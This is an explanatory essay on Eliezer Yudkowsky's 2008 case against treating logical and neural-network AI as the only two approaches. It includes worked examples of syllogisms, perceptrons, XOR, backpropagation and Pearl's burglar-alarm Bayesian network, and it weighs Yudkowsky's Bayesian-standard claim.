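# Yudkowsky's 2008 Case Against Choosing Between Logical and Neural-Network AI, and How It Has Fared

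## Before 2008: logic programs, neural networks and Bayesian networks

In November and December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), published a series of essays about how people should and should not try to build a thinking machine. At the time, people in the field commonly spoke of two rival approaches. Symbolic AI, also called logical AI or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), covers programs that use formal rules to derive conclusions from hand-written statements. Connectionism tries to produce intelligence with neural networks, which consist of simple connected units and learn from data. Yudkowsky argued that these are two designs among very many, not the two halves of the field (the dichotomy claim). He also argued that any system that learns or predicts works to the extent that it approximates probability theory (the Bayesian-standard claim), and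 that people must understand how intelligence works to make reliable progress toward general AI or have any reason to expect it to be safe (the understanding-first claim). Neural networks have since come to dominate the field, and some of his claims have held up better than others.

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, and already held that post when he wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He published the essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson also wrote for the blog, and the two later published their debate there about the future of AI as a book.

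The essays compare logic programs and neural networks with Bayesian networks, which compute with probabilities. A reader can work through the smallest versions of all three by hand.

### Logic programs and their exceptions

The stock example of symbolic AI is a syllogism. A programmer types in "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", and the program prints "Socrates is mortal". In first-order logic, the standard formal language for objects and their properties, the two premises look like this:

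- human(Socrates)
- for all x: human(x) → mortal(x)

The program substitutes Socrates for x in the second line, finds human(Socrates) in its database, and adds mortal(Socrates). It needs no information about what a human is, and it would process "Fido is blue" and "everything blue is heavy" in the same way. The method's strength is that steps like these, which depend only on the form of the statements, lead from true premises to a true conclusion whatever the statements are about, even in a long chain.

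John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, planned to formalise common sense in this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) recounts. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders, stated the ambition in its most general form, as the hypothesis that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Olazaran quotes it in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with people on both sides. On Newell and Simon's account, a program solves a problem by search. It generates structures of symbols and modifies them until one is a solution, using rules of thumb to limit the number of candidates.

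In industry, the approach took the form of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A rule for mechanics might be "if the engine turns over but does not start, and the fuel gauge reads zero, then fill the tank." Marvin Minsky (1990) explained in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that engineers liked these systems because they could respond to each failure by adding a rule. This worked well at first, but each new rule was more likely than the last to interact with the others in unforeseen ways, and there was no good way to decide what the program should do when no rule matched exactly.

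Even a carefully written logic program has trouble with exceptions, and birds became the standard example. The rule "all birds fly" is useful to a program, but it is false. In his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Minsky cited ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions one might think of, and concluded that logic does not suit common sense. A programmer can add exceptions for ostriches, penguins and birds with their feet in concrete, but the list has no end, and nobody keeps such a list in their head.

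Ordinary logic makes this hard because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. "Tweety is a bird" and "birds fly" together imply that Tweety flies. Adding that Tweety is an ostrich, and so cannot fly, produces a contradiction but does not remove the conclusion. People, however, would drop the conclusion when they learned that Tweety is an ostrich. Researchers built several logics that allow this, called nonmonotonic logics, in the late 1970s and 1980s.

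McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, proposed one of the best-known logical methods for handling exceptions. He observed that people and intelligent programs must often jump to the conclusion that the objects they know to have some property are the only ones that have it. The rule for birds becomes "a bird that is not abnormal flies", and circumscription assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts force it to be. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, it follows that Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety is an ostrich and that ostriches are abnormal, that conclusion no longer follows, and there is no contradiction. McCarthy took up Minsky's challenge in these terms in a draft titled *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), so the logicians did have a reply that works on this example.

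Default reasoning works less well when defaults conflict. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Richard Nixon was both, and the two rules alone don't determine whether he was a pacifist. A related difficulty is knowing when to withdraw a conclusion. Take the default "if the alarm sounds there is a burglar, unless there is an earthquake". If the alarm was the only reason to believe there was a burglar, news of an earthquake should cancel that conclusion. If the police have also phoned to say they saw the burglar, the conclusion should stand. A database that stores conclusions without their reasons can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers wrote additional "truth maintenance" programs to track which premises supported which conclusions. These programs handle withdrawing a conclusion, but a plain default rule still can't express how much an earthquake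 should weaken the case for a burglar.

### The perceptron and what it cannot learn

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, based his approach on the brain and wrote his first reports on the perceptron in 1957. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presented it as a model of memory in which learning creates or alters connections between cells rather than storing a copy of what the eye saw. His group then built a perceptron called the Mark 1. According to Olazaran, it filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight output units. Fixed wires, laid largely at random, connected the sensors to the association units. Only the connections from the association units to the outputs could change, and each was an electrical dial turned by a small motor.

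Leave out the fixed wiring, and each output unit does a short sum. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, two weights w₁ and w₂, and a constant b (the bias, which sets how readily the unit fires), the rule is:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody programs the weights. A trainer shows the machine an example, compares its output with the right answer (the target), and adjusts each weight by

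change in wᵢ = η × (target − output) × xᵢ,

where η is a step size. If the output is right, the bracket is zero and nothing moves. If the machine gave 0 and should have given 1, the weights on the active inputs go up; in the opposite case they go down. The bias follows the same rule, as though it were the weight on an input that is always 1. Olazaran dates this rule to 1960, three years after the first perceptron report. The 1958 paper had used other schemes, in which units gained strength by being active.

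For example, the machine can learn OR with this rule, where the answer is 1 if at least one input is 1. Both weights and the bias start at 0, η is 1, and the machine goes through the cases (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) repeatedly in that order. The first error is at (0,1), where the sum is 0 but the answer should be 1, so w₂ and b both rise to 1. On the second pass, (0,0) wrongly gives 1, so b falls to 0; then (1,0) wrongly gives 0, so w₁ and b rise to 1. On the third pass, (0,0) wrongly gives 1 again, and b returns to 0. After these four corrections, w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0, and every answer is right.

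Rosenblatt proved that this was no accident. His convergence theorem guarantees that if some setting of the weights does the task, the rule will reach such a setting in a finite number of steps. Everything then depends on whether one exists, and for a task barely different from OR none does. Exclusive or, XOR for short, asks for 1 if exactly one input is 1. Each of its four cases puts a condition on the weights:

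| x₁ | x₂ | Target | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no numbers satisfy all four. The four cases can be drawn as the corners of a square, which the perceptron divides with a straight line. To compute XOR, that line would have to put one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other, which no straight line can do.

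The proof concerns the adjustable part of the machine, so adding a fixed association unit that fired only when both inputs were on would let it compute XOR. But Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that this kind of fix scales badly. XOR is the two-input case of parity, which asks whether the number of active inputs is odd. To compute parity on a large grid of sensors, at least one association unit must be connected to every sensor. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) noted that a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several pieces.

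### Backpropagation

A second layer of adjustable units removes the obstacle. If one intermediate or "hidden" unit computes OR and another computes AND (1 only if both inputs are 1), an output unit that fires when the first is on and the second is off computes XOR. People knew this in the 1960s, but they lacked a good way for a machine to find the hidden units' weights by itself. The perceptron rule needs a target for each unit it adjusts, and nobody can say in advance what a hidden unit should output. Also, because a unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, a small change in its weights usually has no effect on the output, and so doesn't show which way to adjust them.

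Backpropagation deals with both problems. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. The method replaces the jump with a smooth curve, which at that time was usually the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The network is then a smooth function of its weights, so calculus gives the effect of each weight on the error.

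Take the smallest network with a hidden unit. The input is x = 1. It passes through a first weight w₁ = 0.5 into a sigmoid hidden unit h, and the output is y = w₂h, with a second weight w₂ = 0.5. The target is 1, and the error is E = ½(y − 1)². Running the network forwards gives:

- h = σ(0.5 × 1) = 0.622
- y = 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.311
- E = ½ × (0.311 − 1)² = 0.237

The backward pass starts at the output and works back through the network, calculating the rate at which E changes as each quantity rises. For the output, this rate is y − 1 = −0.689, so the error falls as the output rises. For a weight, the rate is called its gradient. The second weight affects the output in proportion to h, so its gradient is −0.689 × 0.622 = −0.429. The first weight affects the output through the hidden unit. The rate for the hidden unit is −0.689 × 0.5 = −0.344, and the slope of the sigmoid at this point is h(1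 − h) = 0.235, so the first weight's gradient is −0.344 × 0.235 × 1 = −0.081.

Gradient descent now moves each weight against its gradient. With a step of size 1, w₂ goes to 0.929 and w₁ to 0.581. On a second forward pass, the network outputs about 0.596, up from 0.311, and the error drops from 0.237 to 0.082. Both weights moved in a useful direction even though nobody supplied a target for the hidden unit. A larger network repeats the same arithmetic. Each layer reuses the numbers computed for the layer after it, so a single backward sweep yields the gradients for every weight. Training consists of many small steps of this kind over many examples.

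In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book that launched the revival of connectionism, a network took 2,232 training cycles to learn XOR. Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that the network learned at all or that it learned so laboriously. He and Minsky suspected that connectionist theory had weak foundations, because the demonstrations were all toy problems and nobody had shown that performance would hold up at realistic size. This was a fair complaint about the evidence in 1988, but it failed as a forecast, since networks trained by backpropagation took over the field once they were large enough.

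### Bayesian networks

Probability theory treats the burglar alarm as a question of degree from the outset. Its central rule for learning from evidence is Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The left-hand side, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Bayesian updating means revising probabilities by this rule as evidence arrives.

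For one hypothesis and one piece of evidence, this takes a line of arithmetic. For many variables, using a complete table of probabilities is impractical, since the table for thirty yes-or-no variables has over a billion entries. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the Bayesian network, which avoids the need for a complete table, and he described it in his textbook *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable has arrows coming from its parents, the variables it depends on directly. Each variable also has a small table giving its probability for each combination of its parents' values. If none of the thirty variables has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough.

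The burglar alarm is Pearl's own example. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow to the alarm. In the usual textbook version, a burglary has probability 0.001 on a given day and an earthquake 0.002, and the alarm behaves as follows:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 |
| yes | no | 0.94 |
| no | yes | 0.29 |
| no | no | 0.001 |

Suppose the alarm sounds. If there is a burglary, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.94 × 0.998 = 0.940, averaging over whether there is also an earthquake. If there is none, it is 0.29 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.998 = 0.00158. Bayes' theorem then gives:

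P(burglary | alarm) = (0.940 × 0.001) / (0.940 × 0.001 + 0.00158 × 0.999) ≈ 0.37.

The alarm has raised the probability of a burglary from one in a thousand to about 37%. It is still more likely than not that there is no burglar, which may surprise the owner of an alarm this good, but burglaries are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by about five to three. Now the radio reports an earthquake. Only the rows of the table with an earthquake matter any more, and the calculation becomes:

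P(burglary | alarm, earthquake) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.29 × 0.999) ≈ 0.003.

The probability of burglary falls to about 0.3%, an effect called "explaining away" because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. No one had to write a rule linking earthquakes to burglaries. The two are independent until the alarm sounds, and the link then follows from the calculation. If the radio had reported that there was no earthquake, the probability of burglary calculated from the same tables would have risen to about 48%. If the police have seen the burglar, burglary is certain, and news of an earthquake doesn't change that. Default rules had trouble with this pattern. The network has no conclusion to withdraw, because it only revises a probability as evidence arrives.

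To use a Bayesian network, somebody has to draw the graph and fill in the tables, or write a program that estimates them from data. If the graph is a tree, each variable can update by exchanging numbers with its immediate neighbours, and the result is exact. But in a dense graph, the exact calculation can take too long to be practical, so programs approximate the result.

### How the field came to speak of two camps

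Rosenblatt's 1958 paper already uses the word "connectionist", in quotation marks, for his own position. His opponents were other people who modelled brains, not yet the builders of expert systems. They included the young Minsky, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose artificial neurons of 1943 were small logic circuits. Rosenblatt complained that their models were logical contrivances with wiring too precise for any real brain. He wrote that symbolic logic is the wrong language for a system whose organisation is known only roughly, and he formulated his theory in terms of probability instead. The first quarrel between logic and connectionism was therefore about which mathematics to use for neural networks.

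Rosenblatt also made bold claims for his work. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (1958), an article in his laboratory's magazine, he announced a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", though the learning rule he published two years later needs a trainer who knows the right answer at every step. Such claims irritated the founders of symbolic AI, and by 1963 the field had split into opposing sides. That year, the editors Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the leading collection of early AI research, explaining that this "opposing school of thought" had made "barely discernible" progress.

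Funding reinforced the division. According to figures Olazaran takes from the historian James Fleck, ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, supplied about three-quarters of American AI funding in the decade from 1964, and it favoured a few centres of symbolic research. Those centres also had the computers, while a neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute got a machine for its simulations only in 1964, very late in its project. Olazaran concludes that rhetoric and the gathering of allies closed the controversy in the late 1960s, and that the winners' "technical superiority" resulted from the closure rather than causing it.

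That goes too far for XOR, because the four conditions contradict each other regardless of who gets the funding. It does fit how people interpreted the proofs. Papert himself retold the story as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial. The jealous artificial sister sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the other so that she can keep the fortune of "Lord DARPA" (the agency's later name). Readers wanted a verdict on neural networks in general, but the theorems in *Perceptrons* covered only networks with one adjustable layer. Papert admitted to some hostility, but he insisted that the book had therefore shown much less than readers took from it, and that more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do.

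The revival of neural networks in 1986 reopened the matter in the same terms. Knight (1990) introduced connectionism to computer scientists as brain-style computation in place of rule-based symbol manipulation. Five years before Yudkowsky's essays, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the networks, still wrote that multilayer perceptrons were the only explicitly formulated competitors to symbol manipulation (Marcus 2003). The division also shows in citations. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and mapped which of the hundred most cited authors appear together in reference lists. A community-detection algorithm split the map into two clusters. This is good evidence about who reads whom, at least up to 2018, but much weaker evidence about how many kinds of AI there are. For a second comparison, they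 assembled a "connectionist" and a "symbolic" body of literature by searching for terms such as "backprop" for the first and "nonmonotonic reasoning" for the second, and neither list of terms included "Bayesian network".

By 1990 Minsky had lost patience with the rivalry, and wrote that asking which approach is best "is simply a wrong question". He blamed the symbolic side for starting it, through an excessive concern with consistency and proof that left its programs unable to handle exceptions or rough analogies. In his view, the connectionists had then confined themselves to an ideology of their own, that a learning machine should have as little built-in structure as possible. He thought such networks would be poor at parsing sentences, and at any task that requires setting one sub-problem aside while working on another, because they lacked short-term memory. He called opacity their most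 serious fault, since other parts of a system cannot access what a network has stored in its numerical weights. The large networks of the following decades proved him wrong about parsing, but critics still complain about opacity.

Minsky proposed combining the two. In his account, a mind that hears "Mary gave Jack the book" represents it in several forms, including a picture of the scene, a script for how giving goes, and assumptions about Mary and Jack. It also needs managers to switch from one form to another when the first gets stuck. He did not expect a compact theory to explain all this. He suspected that researchers on both sides wanted to explain intelligence as physics explains matter, from as few assumptions as possible, and he thought they would do better to learn from biology, where a brain is the work of thousands of specialised parts. In 2008 Yudkowsky agreed that the choice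 was false, but he looked for the answer in the kind of general mathematics that Minsky had given up on. Minsky's essay lists about a dozen ways for a machine to represent knowledge, including rules, scripts, neural networks and natural language. Probability is not on the list, although Pearl's textbook had been out for two years.

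## 1998 to early 2008: how Yudkowsky came to treat probability theory as the standard

Yudkowsky had already rejected both camps ten years before the essays of late 2008, though for other reasons. In September 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier suggested on a mailing list that people copy the brain's neural networks. He expected memory, analogy and imagination to emerge eventually from artificial networks, because they were so effective at some tasks despite being so simple. In his reply, *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) defined classical AI as the idea that symbols are the basic units of computation and that high-level rules of abstract thought manipulate them. He defined connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly, so "it has to be caught in a neural net". He called both "flat wrong" and wrote that people would have to program thought by hand, with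 a lot of hard work.

His model was Copycat, Douglas Hofstadter's program for solving analogy puzzles, which breaks an analogy down into simpler elements such as bonds and groups. Charpentier also thought that neural networks had an advantage in tolerating contradictions, since a person can believe that the earth is flat and still calculate its radius from the shadows in wells. Yudkowsky answered that anything more than a first-order-logic program can tolerate contradictions. He added that he might even have explained, in the design document for his own AI, how it would estimate probabilities from conflicting ideas, but at this stage probability was a detail of the design.

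### Five layers and no single principle

Four years later, in *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence. He said researchers had seized on one feature of the mind after another, such as deduction or parallel processing, and expected everything else to follow from it. Minsky had made nearly the same complaint in 1990, and both looked to biology instead. Yudkowsky thought intelligence consists of many specialised parts that depend on each other, as the organs of a body do.

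Yudkowsky's own design had five layers. Programmers write the code in the bottom layer and use it to build sensory modalities such as vision. The system abstracts concepts from what it perceives, combines concepts into thoughts, and links thoughts into deliberation, which includes explaining, planning and designing. To show how much happens in a single step, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. In under a second, his mind had turned a flat shape into a solid one, noticed that a glass pyramid would have sharp edges, and rounded them off. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label lacks the information to do this.

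He therefore criticised semantic networks most harshly. These are a symbolic method that stores knowledge as labelled items joined by links. He argued that if someone replaced all the labels with random codes, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". His criticism of neural networks was milder. He called them generically intelligent but not generally intelligent, because people could train them on any problem where small improvements lead towards a solution, within the limits of available computing power. He dismissed the early boast that they shared the brain's parallel architecture, since an earthworm's brain has that too. But he counted it as a real strength that a small disturbance makes a neural network only slightly worse, whereas one wrong bit can crash an ordinary program.

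Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about programming thought by hand. He now expected a butterfly concept written by a programmer to be poorer than one learned from seeing butterflies. He ranked imitating a high-level process without building the layers underneath it as the worst error in AI, and confusing what programmers can build in with what a system must learn as the second worst.

### Probability as a law

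Yudkowsky took back part of this in *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008). He wrote that he had watched AI projects stick to elegant mathematics and never get beyond toy systems, and had concluded that no mathematics simple enough for a neat equation would work for real intelligence. In 2000 he had added "Except for Bayes's Theorem", and he later thought that needing this exception should have made him doubt the rule. He blamed his mistake on reading too few AI books, and the wrong ones. But he didn't regret that expecting no simple answer had led him to spend years on neuroanatomy and psychology.

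*My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) is his account of how he changed his mind, and it starts with a puzzle. A mathematician with two children remarks that at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are? Someone told Yudkowsky that the orthodox answer is 1/3. The children could be boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy or girl-girl, the remark rules out the last, and one of the remaining three is two boys. Yudkowsky had instead considered what else she might have said. A mother of a boy and a girl could just as easily have mentioned the girl, so he gave her a probability of 1/2 of mentioning the boy:

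P(two boys | remark) = (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The answer is 1/3 if somebody asks her whether at least one is a boy and she says yes, because every mother of a boy and a girl would also say yes. People who answer 1/3 to the original puzzle tacitly assume that such a mother would always mention the boy.

This made him a Bayesian, but he still regarded Bayes' theorem as one good tool among others. *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, changed his view. Jaynes derived the rules of probability from a few requirements of consistent reasoning, with ordinary logic as the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. He would solve a problem in several legitimate ways to show that the answers agreed, and when other people got a different answer, he would find their illegitimate step. Yudkowsky concluded that the rules were laws. People may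 have to approximate them because exact calculation takes too much work, but they then do less well than the rules allow.

He wanted the same standard for Friendly AI, his term at the time for a powerful AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it improves itself. Other people's plans for it conflicted, and his only reason for trusting his own seemed to be that he couldn't see why they would fail. He threw out his old theories and studied probability and decision theory. When he read Pearl's textbook on Bayesian networks, he thought of the time he would otherwise have wasted on nonmonotonic logics, an approach he had once considered. Yudkowsky admitted that he no longer remembered the order of some of these events, so the essay is better evidence of what he believed in 2008 than of when he came to believe it.

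### Calculators without arithmetic

Pearl's solution to the burglar alarm problem also appears in *Artificial Addition* (2007), this time as the moral of a fable. Yudkowsky imagined people who add by instinct, the way we see, without knowing how they do it. Their calculators are tables of sums that experts have typed in. A calculator prints "Error: Outrange" when someone enters two hundred plus two hundred. The experts expect to need at least a century to build one that can add as well as a twelve-year-old.

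In the story, some people want to store more facts, and others want a machine that learns sums by watching apples or reading the Web. One person is waiting for computers as powerful as a brain, which he expects early on the morning of 27 April 2031. Another wants to train neural networks to do arithmetic "without we, our creators, ever understanding how they do" it. None of them tries to find out what addition is. A programmer who understands addition can write a few rules for combining digits, while a complete table of sums for two 32-bit numbers would need about eighteen billion billion entries. Yudkowsky had calculated that figure in 2002, when he told a shorter version of the story.

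In 2002 Yudkowsky conceded that the analogy was partly unfair and proved nothing about the real causes of trouble in AI. By 2007 he had a real case to go with it, Pearl's success where the nonmonotonic logics had needed repeated patches. He concluded that clever ways around one's own ignorance tend to fail, and that one can't tell that a problem needs a key insight until one has it. This lesson is an early form of the understanding-first claim.

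Pearl's case is good evidence that some problems can be solved through a compact insight. It doesn't show that intelligence is one of them, which is already assumed in the fable's use of addition as the example. The fable also contains a counterexample, because its people got their ability to add from evolution, which involved no understanding of arithmetic. Building an adder without understanding is therefore possible in that world, although it may be slow and the result may be hard to predict.

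Yudkowsky was harsher on neural networks in *The "Outside the Box" Box* (2007), an essay about people who try to be original and all end up with the same ideas. His example was the outsider who announces that logical AI has failed for decades and that the revolutionary new idea is neural networks, "which work just like the human brain". He replied that people had been repeating this since the 1970s and that there was still "no general intelligence". He compared advocates of neural networks to ageing hippies. Readers later argued over whether this amounted to a forecast. The essay is right that an idea doesn't become true or new because it sounds rebellious, but its argument against neural networks is weak, because nobody had produced general intelligence by any other method either, including Bayesian ones.

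### Why accurate beliefs need evidence

Yudkowsky gave the fullest argument for the Bayesian-standard claim in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, in February 2008. It depends on mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, illustrated the measure with two variables. X has eight equally likely states, which amounts to 3 bits of uncertainty, and Y has four, which amounts to 2 bits. If they were unrelated, there would be 32 possible pairs and 5 bits of uncertainty altogether. Suppose, however, that X and Y are always both even or both odd. Then only 16 pairs are possible and the total is 4 bits. The missing bit is the mutual information:

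I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit,

where H stands for uncertainty in bits. Learning Y cuts the possibilities for X from eight to four. In general, mutual information is above zero exactly when some value of Y changes the probability of some value of X, and that is also what a Bayesian means by calling Y evidence about X.

A mind that starts with no information about some part of the world needs 10 bits to pick out the right possibility from 1,024. A guess would be right only about once in 1,024 attempts. To be right reliably, the mind must encounter something that depends on the facts, and its state must change accordingly. Yudkowsky tied this to the second law of thermodynamics. Someone who knows where the molecules of a gas are and how fast they move can use that knowledge to turn heat into work, so a mind that gained such knowledge from nothing would make a perpetual-motion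 machine possible. He therefore looked for hidden Bayesian updating in any mind that arrives at true beliefs, as you would look for a hidden battery if you saw a wheel spinning with no visible source of power.

He then extended the claim from the whole mind to its parts. He argued that anything in a thought process that helps find the truth must have some Bayesian structure, even if one can see that structure only by looking at the surrounding processes too.

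The first part of Yudkowsky's argument is solid, but it proves less than he wanted. A thermometer with its scale printed upside down carries as much information about the temperature as a good one, but its readings are wrong. So having information isn't the same as having accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky allowed for this by requiring that the mind process some of its evidence "in the right direction", but that requirement doesn't follow from the second law of thermodynamics. Even a good thermometer reads correctly because mercury expands, and it's a stretch to call this reasoning.

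Inborn knowledge raises a different problem. A newborn calf can walk before it has observed much of anything. A defender can answer that evolution did the updating. In a simple model of natural selection,

new share of a gene = old share × its fitness / average fitness,

which has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the old share as the prior probability and fitness in place of the probability of the evidence. The reply works, but only by counting millions of dead ancestors as part of the process by which the calf came to know things.

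Calling a successful system Bayesian can mean that its answers come close to those Bayes' theorem would give, which is a claim about results. It can also mean that something inside the system corresponds to prior probabilities and evidence and combines them as the theorem requires, which is a claim about mechanism. Yudkowsky wrote about mechanism when he described a process "with a sort-of Bayesian structure somewhere", but his argument from information mostly supports a claim about results. Cognitive scientists often make this distinction by following David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the steps it uses to solve it. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant use the distinction in *Bayesian models and neural networks* to reconcile the two traditions. A Bayesian model describes the problem and its best solution, and a neural network may be one way of carrying out that solution.

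### A neural network that does Bayesian arithmetic

Yudkowsky gave an example of a neural network unit that does a Bayesian calculation, though it doesn't look Bayesian. In the example, a program must decide whether something is human from features such as whether it speaks and whether it wears clothes. A method called naive Bayes treats these features as independent once you know whether the thing is human. This is usually not quite true, but it keeps the calculation short, because each feature just multiplies the odds. Yudkowsky pointed out that a single unit with a sigmoid output can do the same calculation if its weights match the logarithms of the right ratios.

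Griffiths and colleagues work out what the weights have to be. For a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0), the weight is

w = log [P(present | human) / P(present | not human)] − log [P(absent | human) / P(absent | not human)].

The bias is the logarithm of the prior odds plus, for each feature, the second logarithm in that formula. Some invented numbers show that it works. Say that half of the things the program meets are human, and use natural logarithms:

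| Feature | Probability if human | Probability if not human | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.39 |
| Wears clothes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.77 |

The bias is −3.58. For something that speaks but wears no clothes, the unit's total input is 4.39 − 3.58 = 0.81, and the sigmoid of that is 0.69. Bayes' theorem gives (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), which is also 0.69.

The unit matches naive Bayes only under certain conditions. Suppose the thing wears clothes and the program has no information about whether it speaks. Naive Bayes leaves speech out of the calculation and gives 0.8. If the program feeds the unit a 0 for speech, the unit gives 0.31, because a 0 means the thing is silent. Training also doesn't always produce the weights in the table. It looks for the weights that best predict the labels, and those will be different if things that speak are more likely to wear clothes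 even within each group.

Yudkowsky guessed that this hidden arithmetic was one reason sigmoid units often work so well. Later practice gives that guess little support. Griffiths and colleagues note that designers of networks with many layers now prefer other units because they make learning easier. Many networks still use a sigmoid or a close relative at the output, though, to turn scores into probabilities. Yudkowsky also predicted that if a neural network works, Bayesians will eventually explain which regularities it exploits and where it fails, and will even attach understandable meanings to its learned weights. This is a much more definite claim than saying that the network must be Bayesian somehow.

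### Can the claim be wrong?

If any method that works counts as approximately Bayesian, the Bayesian-standard claim may forbid nothing. Yudkowsky knew that critics would point to useful methods with no obvious connection to Bayes, and he named regularised linear regression as an example. This method fits a formula to data while penalising large weights, by minimising

Σ (target − prediction)² + λ Σ w²,

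where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It has a Bayesian interpretation. Assume that the data contain random errors that follow a bell curve, and that before seeing any data you expect each weight to lie near zero, again on a bell curve. The most probable weights are then exactly the ones that the method finds, with λ equal to the variance of the errors divided by the prior variance of the weights.

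This apparent success is weak support for Yudkowsky's view, because people can find a prior to fit nearly any penalty. A method that pulled every weight towards 7 would be just as Bayesian, with a prior centred on 7, but it would usually predict badly. Having a Bayesian interpretation therefore doesn't separate the methods that work from those that don't.

Yudkowsky partly conceded the point, writing that someone who knows only that a form of thinking is Bayesian, and not how, has "nothing but a password". But he also wrote that thinking that works is always Bayesian underneath and always must be, which leaves no room for a counterexample. The weak version of his claim rules out learning about the world without evidence from it, but no AI researcher was proposing that. The strong version, in which every useful part has Bayesian structure, would be an important discovery, but the argument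 from thermodynamics doesn't establish it.

Testing the claim requires fixing the right answer before looking at the system. A researcher can design a task with known probabilities, calculate the answers Bayes' theorem implies, and compare them with the system's. But agreement is uninformative if it follows from how the researcher scores the system. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the probability a network gave to the correct answer, as is common in training. The network's average shortfall from the best possible score is then, by definition, its average distance from the exact Bayesian answers. Any network that scores nearly perfectly on such a task must therefore give nearly Bayesian answers, however it works internally.

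Unfamiliar cases are a better test, because a system that really carries out the updating should stay accurate when the probabilities change. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment, published in 2020, in which Dasgupta and others trained a network with only two hidden units to answer probability questions. Each question gave a prior, the reliability of the evidence and an observation. The network did markedly better on new questions when the answers fell within the range it had trained on. People show a similar pattern, and update much more accurately when a problem uses believable numbers. A general-purpose engine for Bayes' theorem would do equally well on both kinds of question, so the experiment counts against the view that the human mind is such an engine. A network that stores and reuses the results of past inferences fits the data.

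## November 2008: the argument that the two camps are a false choice

Yudkowsky argued that the choice between logical and neural-network AI is a false one in three essays that appeared within five days in November 2008. The earliest, *Selling Nonapples* (2008), came out on 13 November. It is about robots, and it argues that someone who rejects one design has not yet chosen another. It hardly mentions logic or neural networks.

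### Two ways to program a robot

Yudkowsky criticised the subsumption architecture designed by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks built robots from many small modules that act by reflex. The modules exchange messages without waiting for one another, and no part of the robot keeps a model of the world or makes a plan. One insect-like robot lifts its leg higher when the leg hits an obstacle, without storing a description of the obstacle or working out a route around it. Brooks held that intelligence emerges when such a system interacts with its surroundings, and he called the approach "nouvelle AI".

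Yudkowsky complained that such robots are very hard to program. A single reflex is easy to write, but each new one may interfere with the others. If any two modules can interact, the programmer has to consider 45 pairs for ten modules and 4,950 for a hundred. Yudkowsky believed this was why few commercial systems used the architecture, though he mentioned one that had made a lot of money, the Roomba vacuum cleaner from Brooks's company iRobot.

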